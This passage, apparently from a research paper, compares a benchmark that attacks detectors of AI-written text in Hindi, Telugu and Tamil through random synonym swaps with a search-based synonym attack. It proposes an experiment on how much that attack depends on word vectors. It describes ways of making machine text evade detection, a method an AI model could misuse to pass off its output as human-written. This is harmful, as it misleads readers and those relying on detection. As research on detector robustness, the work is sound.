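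*IndicDetect* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, taking synonyms from lists compiled by hand rather than from word vectors. It replaces each listed word with a fixed probability and picks the synonym at random. Because it does not search for the most damaging swap, its results are not comparable with TextFooler's. But all three languages are among Lent's 70, and Telugu is one of the seven in Lent's low-resource average. Running Lent's search once with these lists and once with fastText vectors would show how much of the attack's success in those languages depends on the vectors.
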